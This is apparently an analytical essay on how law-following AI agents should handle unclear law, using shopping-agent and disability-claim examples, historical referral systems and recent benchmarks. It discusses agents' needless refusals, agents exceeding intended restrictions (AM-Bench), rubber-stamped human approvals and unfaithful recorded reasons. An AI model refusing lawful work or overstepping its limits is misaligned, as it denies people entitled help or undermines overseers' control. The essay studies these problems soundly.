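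In these cases the request was clearly lawful and the model mistook it for a dangerous one, so they provide little evidence about requests whose legality is in real doubt. Demir's test of legal citations is closer to that problem, although a missing precedent differs from a disputed one. In that test, the extra caution of requiring a second model to agree made needless referrals to a person about four times as common.

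Needless refusals are hard to identify when competent lawyers disagree. Suppose an agent declines 200 doubtful requests and courts later hold that 120 of the acts would have been lawful. Whether the agent was wrong to refuse those 120 depends on how the harm of an unlawful act compares with the benefit of a lawful one. If each request had a 40 percent chance of being unlawful and the harm would have been three times the benefit, the agent was right to refuse all of them. If the harm would only have equalled the benefit, it should have accepted them all. Researchers therefore have to state a ratio of harm to benefit before they can count needless refusals.

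Researchers can study whom an AI agent's refusals disadvantage when the law is in doubt. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to withhold rent because the heating is broken, and a landlord asks it to keep a deposit because of a stained carpet. Researchers could choose pairs of requests like these that lawyers consider equally doubtful and equally harmful if unlawful. If the agent refused 60 percent of the tenants' requests and 20 percent of the landlords', its caution would favour landlords. Its developer might not notice, since each refusal would look prudent on its own.

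### Two defaults at the login page

Suppose two developers each give their own version of the kettle-buying agent a default, and both agents accept the forecast that the store has a 64.8 percent chance of winning.

The first developer tells the agent to refuse if the risk of a breach is 5 percent or more, so the agent stops. It would also have stopped at a forecast risk of 10 percent, even though most lawyers would then have expected the customer to win.

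The second borrows Gorsuch's version of lenity and tells the agent to treat an act as permitted unless the statute forbids it beyond reasonable doubt. A 35.2 percent chance that the purchase is lawful is a reasonable doubt, so the agent logs in and buys the kettle. If the developer had borrowed Kavanaugh's version, the agent would have looked for the best reading of the statute, found that it favoured the store, and not bought the kettle.

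A defender of the first developer can object that lenity is a rule for courts deciding whether to punish someone. It isn't a reason to go ahead, and a careful person often avoids a doubtful act even if lenity might save her from punishment. The objection is sound, so lenity doesn't require the agent to buy. But the law also doesn't require people to avoid every act with a 5 percent chance of being illegal. Both developers have added a choice of their own, one favouring the store and the other the customer.

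The two defaults also differ in who has to persuade Congress to clarify the law. Gorsuch quotes an earlier opinion that praised lenity for placing "the weight of inertia" on the party best able to get Congress to speak clearly. In a prosecution, that party is the government. If shopping agents refuse to buy, their developers have to lobby for permission, but if the agents buy, the stores have to sue or lobby for a ban. Amazon has the money to lobby or sue, while the customer who wants a kettle does not.

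## Asking humans to decide

Both developers in the login page example decided how their agent would respond before any customer made a request. A third developer could have the agent escalate instead, so that it stops, asks a person and waits for the answer. Lawfare warns that an agent would lose much of its efficiency if it had to consult lawyers on every legal question, so it needs to ask selectively.

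If escalation works, a human makes the value judgment and the agent carries it out. But the agent still chooses the person, writes the question and works out what the answer means for its task, and each of these can affect the result.

### From a doubt to a stored answer

Suppose an agent that decides disability claims receives one from a woman who looks after her two small grandchildren for five hours a day without pay. The statute doesn't specify whether someone who does this is "unable to work". If the agent notices the doubt, which it may not, since any trigger misses some doubts and raises some false ones, it has to choose whom to ask. The applicant knows what she does all day, the department's lawyers know the statute, and the office manager knows how colleagues have treated similar claims. If the manager is under pressure to cut spending and the lawyers are not, the agent's choice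 between them may decide the claim. The department can remove most of this discretion by requiring the agent to send questions of fact to applicants and questions of meaning to the lawyers.

The agent gains more influence by framing the question. It could ask a lawyer, "Does unpaid care of relatives count as work?" or "Can someone who lifts and feeds two toddlers for 25 hours a week be unable to work?" Both questions are accurate, and a lawyer might well answer no to both, which would help the applicant in the first case and defeat her claim in the second. An agent could write the second question without trying to mislead, because its training led it to treat physical effort as more relevant than pay.

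A standard form would limit the agent's influence on the official's decision. The agent would have to quote the statute, attach the applicant's file and give the best argument for each side, without revealing which side it prefers. The department could also measure the effect of wording by giving two versions of the question to separate groups of 100 officials. If 60 officials in the first group would pay the benefit and only 30 in the second would, the agent's choice of words is deciding many claims.

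While it waits, the agent has to work out which parts of the job depend on the answer. It can check the applicant's address, but it shouldn't tell her to expect a refusal.

Suppose the lawyer replies that unpaid family care does not count as work. The next week, a man applies who looks after a neighbour's child, and the neighbour lets him live in a spare room rent-free. The neighbour is not family, and free rent is arguably pay, so the agent must decide whether the lawyer's answer covers him. Published guidance raises the same problem, but its drafters had many cases in mind, while the lawyer was considering only the grandmother's case.

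The agent also has to store the answer for later claims. If it records "unpaid care is not work", it will ask fewer questions, but it will apply the lawyer's decision to people she never considered. Recording "caring for two grandchildren for five hours a day is not work" stays close to what she decided, but saves her almost no questions. The lawyer can make this choice herself by writing down the scope of her answer, her reasons and an expiry date. Each answer then takes longer to produce but is much safer to reuse.

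### Courts that had to ask the legislature

Some governments have tried to run their courts this way. The Roman emperor Justinian reserved the interpretation of doubtful laws to himself, and Louis XIV told French judges in 1667 to bring their doubts to the king. The best-known attempt came during the French Revolution. The revolutionaries distrusted judges, whose predecessors had blocked royal reforms, and wanted to keep them out of lawmaking. Stone Sweet's *Why Europe Rejected American Judicial Review and Why It May Not Matter* describes the ideal judge of the period as a virtual "slave of the legislature".

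A law of August 1790 told courts to turn to the legislature whenever they thought a law needed interpreting or a new one was necessary. Lawyers call this procedure the *référé législatif*, or legislative referral. It was optional, since a judge who considered the law clear had no reason to use it.

A compulsory version followed later that year. A new national court, the Tribunal de cassation, could quash a judgment that misapplied the law and send the case to another court. If the second court decided the same way, the Tribunal could quash that judgment too. If a third court still agreed with the first two, the question went to the legislature, which issued a decree declaring what the law meant, and the Tribunal had to follow it.

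The referrals gave legislators a lot of detailed work. Jacqueminot's report on one of them, *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot*, ran to nearly 40 printed pages in year VI of the revolutionary calendar (1797–98). It concerned a law from year II, about four years earlier.

Courts could use the optional referral to avoid deciding awkward cases, and the parties had to wait. The procedure also undermined the revolutionaries' aim of separating lawmaking from judging, because a legislature that interprets a statute during a lawsuit knows who will win. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the drafters of the Civil Code, made a similar objection to rulers who settle private disputes under the name of legislation. In 1804, article 4 of the code ended the optional referral by forbidding judges to refuse to decide. The compulsory referral passed to the government in 1807, and in 1837 parliament gave the Court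 of Cassation, the Tribunal's successor, the last word.

Prussia adopted a similar rule in its General Code of 1794, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces in English. A judge who doubted the meaning of a law had to report the doubt to a law commission, without naming the parties, and base his decision on its ruling. The parties could still appeal. If he found no law on the point, he had to decide for himself, using general principles and rules for similar cases, and report the gap to the chief of justice.

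Leaving out the names was a sensible protection against bias, and an AI agent could easily copy it. But the system as a whole did not last. The commission had to issue volumes of supplementary rules, and judges went on following earlier decisions although the code forbade it. In 1798, four years after the code took effect, the king dropped the duty to refer. Judges then interpreted doubtful laws themselves and reported their doubts afterwards, so that legislators could fix the text.

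The French and Prussian systems both required judges to refer doubtful questions to a central body, but left each judge to decide whether he was in doubt. The central body could not keep up with the questions. An AI agent's developer can hire more reviewers more easily than a state can enlarge its legislature, but these reviewers have none of the legislature's authority, which was the reason for referring questions to it.

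### Questions that courts and companies still refer

Modern referral procedures are narrower. A US federal court applying unclear state law can often certify the question to the state's highest court instead of predicting how that court would rule (an *Erie* guess). In the European Union, national courts can refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice. A company that is unsure whether a plan would break US securities law can ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission for a no-action letter, in which the staff say they would not recommend enforcement.

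| Procedure | Typical volume | Typical delay | Whether the answer settles the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified question | Small, since federal courts use it sparingly | Months, sometimes more than a year | Yes, for that state's law |
| Preliminary reference | More than 500 a year | About a year and a half, or a few months if urgent | Yes, for EU law |
| No-action letter | Hundreds of requests in a busy year | Weeks to months | No, it only states the staff's position |

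*McKesson v. Doe* shows how long certifying a question can take. An unknown person at a protest in Louisiana threw an object that injured a police officer, and the officer sued the protest's organiser. In November 2020 the US Supreme Court told the appeals court to ask Louisiana's judges whether state law allowed such a claim. The appeals court sent the question in June 2021, and the state court answered yes in March 2022, more than five years after the officer sued.

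When an appeals court refers a question of state law to state judges, it sometimes tells them that they need not keep to its wording, so they can answer a better question than the one they received. A person reviewing an AI agent's question should have the same freedom, but she can use it only if she sees enough of the case to notice that the question is a bad one.

European courts also face the trigger problem. National courts whose decisions cannot be appealed must refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but the 1982 *Cilfit* judgment excuses them if the answer leaves no room for "any reasonable doubt". A research note from the Court of Justice examines how the top courts of 28 member states have understood that phrase. *Cilfit* requires a national court to be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to judges elsewhere in the Union, which is close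 to asking an agent whether competent lawyers would disagree. The national court also keeps some discretion after the Court of Justice has answered, because it applies the ruling to the facts.

No-action letters are the closest match to what an agent's developer might want, because a company can ask before it acts, without a lawsuit. However, a letter covers only the facts the company described, does not stop a private party from suing, and depends on the agency's willingness to answer. In November 2025, the SEC's staff announced that they would not respond substantively that season to most requests about leaving shareholder proposals off the ballot, citing limited resources after a government shutdown and the guidance they had already published.

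### Whether agents ask, and when

Escalating a decision to humans works only if the agent asks them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 48 computer tasks, each in one complete version and six versions in which something was ambiguous or missing. It combined five models with four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), for 20,160 runs in all. Agents asked for clarification in 31.8 percent of runs when the instructions left out the goal, but in only 5.8 percent when a restriction on their conduct was ambiguous and 4.9 percent when it was missing.

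The ambiguous restrictions are the best comparison with unclear law. One task prohibited using clearly secret material but described tools for reading profiles as resources for the job. Across all runs with an ambiguous restriction, agents finished the work 72.3 percent of the time but stayed within the intended limits only 46.6 percent of the time. They evidently stop more readily when they don't know what to produce than when they don't know what is allowed. A law-following agent needs the opposite habit, because the law mostly limits how it may do a job it understands well.

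The study tested short instructions from users, and models might treat statutes with more care. The results also depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent for the other three harnesses. A developer can therefore make an agent ask more often without retraining the model.

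An agent can also ask about the wrong things. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks, most of which contained three to five obstacles, such as a missing definition or two contradictory requirements. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing information only when asked about one of the obstacles. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information in advance, but only 39.3 percent when it had to ask. It asked about 61.2 percent of the obstacles, and 54.3 percent of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14 percent of the obstacles.

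Developers have since released stronger models, and Trinh and colleagues found that training can improve this skill. They rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions about more of the obstacles, and its gains on one type of task carried over to the other. They also found that agents cannot ask everything at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and no access to the database, it asked about 11 percent of the obstacles. Legal doubts can also appear late, for instance when an agent reaches a login page and finds a notice forbidding AI agents.

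An answer loses value as the work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information to agents at fixed points in a task. If C(t) is the share of the actions taken by time t that depended on the missing information, they put an upper limit on the value of an answer at that time:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

If an AI system has already guessed at 40 percent of the actions that depend on a human's answer, the answer can be worth at most 60 percent of what it was worth at the start. In one set of tasks, agents that learned their goal a tenth of the way through succeeded almost as often as agents that knew it from the beginning, but those that learned it 70 percent of the way through did no better than those that never learned it.

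For legal questions, counting the actions an agent takes on a guess can understate the loss. An agent that logs in unlawfully at the third of 50 steps has taken very few such actions, but no later answer can make the login lawful, so the agent has to ask before the step that may be unlawful. In 300 sessions where they were free to ask, the models that Gulati and colleagues tested mostly asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

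Records of ordinary use are a little more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of cases). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13 percent) and to get approval for an action (11 percent). Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and none of the common reasons it lists concerns the law.

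### What people do with the questions

The person who receives the question may not consider it carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

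Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company has a commercial interest in justifying that change, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant requests wear people down, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting attacks.

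A doubtful point of law is much harder to spot than a dangerous command. If an agent writes "I read the statute as permitting this login. Continue?" and the person clicks yes without thinking, the agent has decided the question, but the record shows a human approval. That may be worse than openly letting the agent decide, because an auditor will believe that a person did.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests for individual permissions. Plans are larger decisions and come up less often. This suggests that a developer should send people a few important questions and ask them to choose between readings of the law, without recommending an answer. The developer could also mix in questions with known answers, as Anthropic did, to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

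### Training a system to defer

Researchers in machine learning have studied how a system can learn when to hand a case to a human, a method called learning to defer. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag set out a general version in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The system learns two things together, how to answer and when to leave the answer to the expert. With an explicit cost for asking, training minimises the average of

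(1 − r) × L(system) + r × (L(human) + c)

Here r is 1 if the system defers to a human and 0 if it answers, L is the loss from a wrong answer, and c is the loss added by asking. The system should defer when the human's expected loss plus c is lower than its own expected loss. Suppose L is 1, c is 0.1, and on some type of case the system is wrong 20 percent of the time and a human 5 percent. The expected loss is then 0.15 from deferring and 0.20 from answering, so the system defers. If tired reviewers are wrong 15 percent of the time, the expected loss from deferring rises to 0.25 and the system should answer.

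Training compares a system's answers with correct ones, but there may be no correct answer when it is unclear how the law applies. The developer can use officials' decisions instead, but the system then learns to agree with those officials and relies on their values where the law is unclear. That may be acceptable if a legislature chose those officials to decide such cases.

The objective also takes no account of who has the right to decide. A system that learned from Anthropic's experiment would never defer to people on dangerous commands, because the automated check caught far more of them than people did. A supporter of law-following AI may want an accountable official to decide certain questions, even if the official makes more mistakes than the system would. Minimising errors will not produce that arrangement, so the developer has to impose it as a separate rule.

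### Fifty hours of review a day

The time people spend on review depends on how many questions the AI system asks. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, 2 percent of them raise an unclear legal question, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each question. The 200 questions would take 50 hours of review a day, or ten people spending five hours each. False alarms could take more time than the real questions. If the agents also flagged a tenth of the 9,800 clear tasks, reviewing those would add 245 hours a day.

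Storing answers reduces the reviewers' work because many tasks raise the same question. Suppose 150 of the 200 questions are instances of 30 common ones and the other 50 are new. On the first day, reviewers answer each common question once and all the new ones, for a total of 80 reviews that take 20 hours. From the second day, they answer only that day's 50 new questions, which takes 12.5 hours. Checking the 30 stored answers once a month, in case the law has changed, adds 7.5 hours.

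The saving depends on the agents matching tasks to stored answers correctly, as with the grandmother and the man with the free room. Each common question comes up five times a day on average, so a wrong answer that nobody notices for 90 days affects 450 tasks. A reviewer could check a random 15 of the 150 matches each day, which would take an hour at four minutes each.

Stored answers don't help with urgent new questions. If ten of the 50 new questions need an answer within five minutes, a 15-minute review is too slow for them even with no queue. If tasks arrive evenly around the clock and the reviewers work an eight-hour shift, about 33 of the 50 arrive when the office is closed. Many of those can wait until morning, but some can't, such as what to do about a gas leak behind a tenant's locked door.

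Agents need a default for urgent cases in which no reviewer answers in time. If they go ahead, a user who wants something legally doubtful can avoid review by setting a two-minute deadline. Holding back by default removes that incentive but is dangerous in real emergencies. The developer could let agents act without an answer only where waiting threatens someone's life or health, and have a reviewer examine each such case the next day.

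### Permission from the customer and an answer about the law

When the agent gets to the store's login page, it can reach the customer in seconds. She can consent, confirm the facts, or buy the kettle herself, but she cannot settle what the anti-hacking statute means.

The wording of the agent's question affects how informed her consent is. If the agent asks, "Shall I log in and buy it?", she will probably say yes without knowing that the store forbids AI agents. If the agent tells her about the ban and the legal doubt, her consent is better informed, but it also creates a record that she knew of the store's objection, which the store or a prosecutor could use against her. A developer might be tempted to collect such approvals to shift the blame to its customers. An honest message would therefore explain that she may be taking a legal risk and that she can avoid it by logging in herself.

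The store could resolve the doubt by giving permission, since the access would then be authorized on either reading of the statute, but it has already refused. A lawyer could give the customer an opinion, but it would cost many times as much as a kettle and would be another prediction of what a court would decide.

She cannot ask the people with authority to settle the law. Federal courts do not give advisory opinions, and no agency issues no-action letters about the anti-hacking statute. The agent's developer is better placed to ask. If the store has threatened to sue, the developer can ask a court to declare whether the access is lawful. The same question arises at every customer's login, so the developer could save the court's answer and apply it to every later purchase from that store.

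The case might take years, and the customer wants her kettle today. Until a court rules, the agent can help her most by showing her the kettle on the store's public product page, explaining why it is stopping there, and letting her log in and pay.

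## Whose values fill the choices that remain

The kettle-buying agent can avoid the legal question by letting its customer log in and pay, but other agents will still have to make choices after their developers have tried every remedy. Suppose the agent that decides disability claims refuses the man who minds a neighbour's child in return for a free room. It asks nobody because it has judged that the lawyer's answer about the grandmother covers him too. Choices like this, which remain with the AI after deference, prediction, defaults and escalation, are its residual discretion. How much they weaken the case for binding AI by law depends on where the values behind them come from and who can correct those values.

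### What developers write about law and judgment

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally relies on good judgment more than detailed rules, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions. It treats the rule of law as one of several values for Claude to weigh, and Claude's conscience is meant to act as a backstop where the law would permit something terrible. The original constitution borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but Kolt and colleagues note that the revised one does not.

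Anthropic also expects that the constitution itself will sometimes be unclear. Claude should then choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given its wording and Anthropic's explanations and intentions. This resembles Dworkin's method for judges and has the same drawback, since Claude must judge for itself which reading is most coherent.

OpenAI's Model Spec treats law more like a fixed rule and requires models to comply with applicable laws. Its "chain of command" ranks OpenAI's rules above those of the business that deploys the model, and the business's above the user's. When a request is unclear, the model should consider what the person probably meant and may need to ask. The ranking determines whose instruction prevails but not what a vague instruction means. Kolt and colleagues observe that a principle like "uphold fairness" is explained by only a few short scenarios.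 Similarly, an instruction to obey the law doesn't settle whether a shopping agent may log in against a store's wishes.

Both documents therefore leave room for a developer's values to fill the gaps in the law. That is a problem for anyone who wanted public law to replace those values, but it is different from a model acquiring values nobody intended. People can read a published principle and object to it, and the company can change it. An unintended leaning is not written down, so the company has no text to amend and outsiders may discover the leaning only by testing the model.

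It can be hard to tell which of a model's behaviours its developer intended. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and refused to draw a white couple although it drew couples of other races. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the resulting controversy as a reason to prefer law to developers' values. Google had deliberately trained Gemini to show a range of people, but said that it had not allowed for requests where this made no sense, and that the model had become more cautious than it intended. Nobody could have told from Gemini's outputs alone which part of this behaviour Google had chosen.

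Publishing a document also helps only if the company uses it. Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to have access to the specifications and system prompts in use, with trade secrets removed if necessary. (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.) Even then, a model may not follow these documents, so outsiders would still need to test the model.

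### Decided cases and ranked principles

Caputo proposes guiding models with decided cases, as precedents guide a court, and with general principles ranked by importance. He thinks the two would work best together.

For cases, he starts with a method developed by researchers at the University of Washington, some of whom he now works with. They begin with a few cases, and experts name a feature that might matter, such as a user's age. A language model then writes versions of each case that differ only in that feature, and people decide each version. A model that learns from these decisions should pick up where the answer changes, for example when a child becomes an adult.

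Caputo objects that the experts have already decided which features matter. He would have members of the public choose principles first. A model would generate borderline cases under each principle, and people would decide them and explain why. For shopping agents, some participants might start from the principle that a customer controls her account, and others from the principle that a store controls its computers. Both groups might accept an agent that identifies itself and buys one kettle, and reject one that hides its identity and copies 10,000 prices.

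Those shared answers would be what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept the same outcome for different reasons. Future agents could treat these answers as fixed points. If one turned out to be a mistake, people could reverse it or add a case that limits it. Caputo compares such corrections to Congress passing a law to overturn a court's decision. The model would still have to work out how far each correction extends, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others.

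Ranked principles would help when two values conflict. Following Dworkin, Caputo suggests that a model should generally respect majority opinion but give it less weight where basic rights are at stake. People could correct such a model by rewording or reranking a principle. This would change many more decisions than reversing one case, including some that nobody had considered.

General principles can be dangerous. Caputo recounts Sunstein's criticism of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman against her will. Sunstein blames Justice Holmes for relying on a very general principle of public welfare without testing it against narrower principles that also explained the earlier cases. An AI told to serve the public good could make a similar mistake. Caputo concedes that it is unclear how to build ranked principles into models so that those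 principles reliably take priority.

Neither method changes the law. Even if a thousand volunteers agree that shopping agents may log in, a judge can still find the access unauthorized. A law-following agent could use the volunteers' decisions only to choose between readings that the statutes and precedents leave open. But that choice would then rest on judgments that people had made in public and could revise.

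### Constitutions that the public writes

In 2023, Anthropic invited about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Buyl and colleagues' study took its 21 principles from this project. Caputo calls the process majoritarian, because the resulting constitution contained the statements that most voters supported and left out minority views.

The danger is clearest where the majority has little at stake. Suppose 1,000 people vote on how strictly an agent should read "unable to work" for a disability benefit that 200 of them receive and the other 800 have never needed. If the 800 prefer the strict reading, the 200 lose, even if they know far more about what counts as being able to work. Caputo proposes protecting some minority interests at a higher level of the constitution, as a bill of rights does.

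*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) suggests that a constitution for AI could address the lack of democratic legitimacy in AI decisions. If the public wrote the constitution, people could also correct an agent by amending the text. But amendments take time, and an agent with users in forty countries has no single public to consult. Voting for a vague phrase also doesn't make it clearer, so a public constitution would need decided cases to show what its principles mean.

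If a legislature enacted the constitution, the constitution's answers would become law and the gap would shrink. Without enactment, a publicly written constitution is still better than one a company wrote alone, but the company has to choose whom to invite and whether to obey the result.

### Reasons on the record

The previous methods guide a choice before the agent makes it, but a developer can also have the agent record its reasons so that a court or regulator can review the choice afterwards. Kolt and colleagues point out that legal systems already use reasons this way, because the public cannot watch officials make every decision. Under American administrative law, whether an agency's decision is lawful depends partly on the reasons the agency gave.

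A useful record needs more than a paragraph of justification. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) recommends stating which jurisdiction and courts an AI system considered, what period its sources cover, which method of interpretation it used and which treatises it relied on. It also recommends that systems present competing readings and link each claim to the passage that supports it. In the login page example, the record would therefore name both *Power Ventures* and *Van Buren* and explain why the agent followed one of them.

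With such records, a regulator who rejected a reading of the law could find all the decisions that relied on it and order the agency to reopen them. That would be much harder if a thousand officials had each kept brief notes in their own words. Some harm would remain, since a person who lost her home while waiting for a benefit may not get the home back.

But recorded reasons may be false. Kolt and colleagues warn that a model's explanation often fails to show what produced its answer. Human judges' opinions have the same weakness, as Spamann and Klöhn showed using a war crimes case. A reviewer should therefore also test the agent with matched cases that differ only in a fact that ought not to matter.

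The reviewer shouldn't wait for complaints either, because people rarely complain about a decision in their favour. Random checks avoid this problem. If an agent applies a bad reading in 1 percent of its decisions, the chance that 300 randomly chosen decisions include at least one example is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the reviewer can recognise a bad reading of the law. In borderline cases she may simply disagree with the agent, and her values then replace the agent's. Supporters of law-following AI consider this an improvement if she holds a public office and has to defend her decision.

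### Sixty thousand claims and one reading

The objection from unclear law is most serious when one model makes the same choice many times. Suppose a thousand benefits officials each decide 60 unclear claims a year, and each outcome depends on whether the official reads "unable to work" strictly or generously. Half the officials read it strictly, so they refuse 30,000 claims. If the department replaces all the officials with copies of one agent that slightly but consistently prefers the strict reading, all 60,000 claims are refused.

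The courts may do little to correct the agent's reading of the law. If one in a thousand of the 60,000 refused applicants sues, the department faces 60 lawsuits. It can pay those 60 people before any judge rules, and the other 59,940 may never learn that the law was unclear. If the agent had chosen the generous reading, no applicant would have had a reason to sue, and taxpayers might not have noticed the extra spending.

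*Law*, a section of Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, explains that standards are more flexible than rules but give judges more power over outcomes. An agent that applies a standard also gets that power, which the public normally gives only to people it can hold to account. Voters can replace the politicians who appoint judges, and legislators can change a statute if they dislike a ruling, but neither can easily respond to an agent's interpretation if they don't know about it.

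Some supporters of legal approaches to AI hope to keep lawmaking in human hands. *Learning Societal Values from Law as Part of an AGI* proposes that only people make the law and that developers build AI systems capable of interpreting it. But if Hart was right about penumbral cases, an AI system that interprets "unable to work" for the bedridden applicant is also making a little law. Sixty thousand such decisions would amount to a policy on disability that no person had made.

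*Public Constitutional AI* argues that better control of AI would not be enough for democratic legitimacy, which it describes as a continuing exchange between the law and the community that lives under it. It holds that AI cannot take part in that exchange. A judge and a model can both respond to public criticism, but only the judge has to live under the rules she announces.

A government could partly answer this objection by having a minister adopt the agent's reading and defend it in public. Citizens would then argue with the minister, and the agent would only apply her policy. But the minister can adopt only readings that somebody has shown her. A leaning that no trigger flags and no reviewer notices would remain outside democratic control, so this answer depends on how good the records and checks are.

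### What law still rules out

A supporter of law-following AI can reply that human officials already use discretion and that few of their decisions reach a court either. Appeals judges' politics affected their rulings even when *Chevron* required them to defer. The fair comparison is therefore between an agent and the officials it would replace. This is a good reply to anyone who demands an interpreter with no values, but it doesn't answer the concern about scale. A strict official affects the 60 people whose claims she decides, and a more generous colleague treats the next 60 differently.

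Another reply is that law limits an agent's choices even when it doesn't determine the answer. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, imagines a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500. The best available room costs $1,000, and an equally good one in neighbouring Indianapolis costs much less. If ChatGPT followed the principles that govern human agents, it could neither choose a worse room to earn OpenAI a higher commission nor blackmail the hotelier into a discount.

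ChatGPT still has to choose between price and location, and the choice depends on whether the user is going to the race. It can ask him, although Boeglin notes that an agent will not always be able to ask. The law has removed the worst options, and the user's own values are what matter in choosing among the rest.

An agent deciding disability claims is a less reassuring case. The law forbids it to refuse claimants because of their religion or to favour those who offer bribes, so its values have less influence than they would without law. But the choice that remains may determine whether a claimant can pay her rent, so even a little discretion can let an agent do a lot of harm.

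Kolt and colleagues offer a more modest defence. They describe law as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical conduct that is necessary but not sufficient, and they say other methods should supplement it. On this view, the discretion that law leaves to an AI system does not refute the proposal, because its supporters never claimed that law would settle everything.

This defence works best where the law has no rule. If no statute forbids an agent to flatter its users, the legal minimum is clear, and a developer can add a rule against flattery. The defence works less well where the law is ambiguous, because people then dispute what the minimum is. At the login page, Amazon and its customer disagree about whether the purchase falls below the minimum, and whoever interprets the statute has to decide. The minimum is still clear for extortion and fraud, where supporters of law-following AI most need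 it.

Kolt and colleagues also point out that every set of rules in ordinary language is ambiguous, including the documents that companies write for their models. Removing the law would therefore leave the agent with at least as much room for its own values. Law at least has precedents, methods of interpretation and rules about who may change it. This comparison is the best answer to the objection because, although an agent's values, or its developer's, will affect some unclear cases under law, abandoning law would let them affect clear cases too.

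### Equal treatment or useful disagreement

Replacing a thousand officials with one agent could also be fairer. Two applicants with the same disability would get the same answer, whereas before, one might have lost because a strict official happened to open her file. Correction would also be faster, since one change to the agent's instructions would apply to every later claim. But Kolt and colleagues warn that language models' answers include an element of chance, which could make decisions more arbitrary, so the department would have to check that its agent treats like cases alike.

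If both readings are equally likely to be right, the agent and the officials will make the same number of mistakes on average. The officials are certain to get 30,000 claims wrong, while the agent has an even chance of getting all 60,000 right or all 60,000 wrong. A department confident that it will discover a mistake quickly might accept that gamble, but one that relies on lawsuits to discover mistakes probably should not.

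Agents that follow the law uniformly can still differ in other ways. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that legal limits would let developers and users give agents a wider variety of values, because the law would already prevent most of the harm that developers now use shared values to prevent. For example, one agent could be thrifty and another devout, as long as neither broke the law. This variety would not extend to what the law means, though disagreement about that has its own use.

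Courts learn from disagreement about the law. The US Supreme Court often takes up a question because appeals courts have answered it differently, and by then it can see how each answer has worked in practice. If every agent adopted the first available reading, later judges would have less to compare. O'Keefe and colleagues think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve. Kolt and colleagues similarly worry about AI systems that never contest an established interpretation.

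A department could preserve some disagreement by using the strict reading in one region and the generous reading in another for a year, then publishing the results. This would deliberately treat similar people differently, which may be unacceptable for a benefit people need to live on. The same experiment would be easier to defend for shopping agents, where a wrong answer wastes a few minutes or loses a few sales.

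Uniformity is also a danger in the courts that correct the agents, because one trial judge's mistake could spread to every law-following agent. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to put more pressure on judges to use their power over the agents as the agents do more important work. The randomly chosen panels of trial judges they propose have a precedent in certain election cases, which Congress sends first to three judges because the decisions need unusually wide public acceptance.

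The benefit of a panel is easy to calculate. Suppose 20 percent of trial judges hold an eccentric view of the anti-hacking statute. A single judge chosen at random has a 20 percent chance of holding it. If three judges vote independently, the chance that at least two of them hold it is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The panel cuts the risk by about half. Random selection may matter even more, because a company that can choose where to sue can look for a judge who already holds the view it wants.

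However, panels suppress unusual views whether or not they are right. If the 20 percent have understood the statute better than their colleagues, a panel makes their reading less likely ever to govern the agents. Congress could reduce this problem by limiting each panel's ruling to one region until a higher court decides the question. Agents might then buy kettles for customers in Ohio but refuse to in California, and the higher court could compare the results before choosing a reading.
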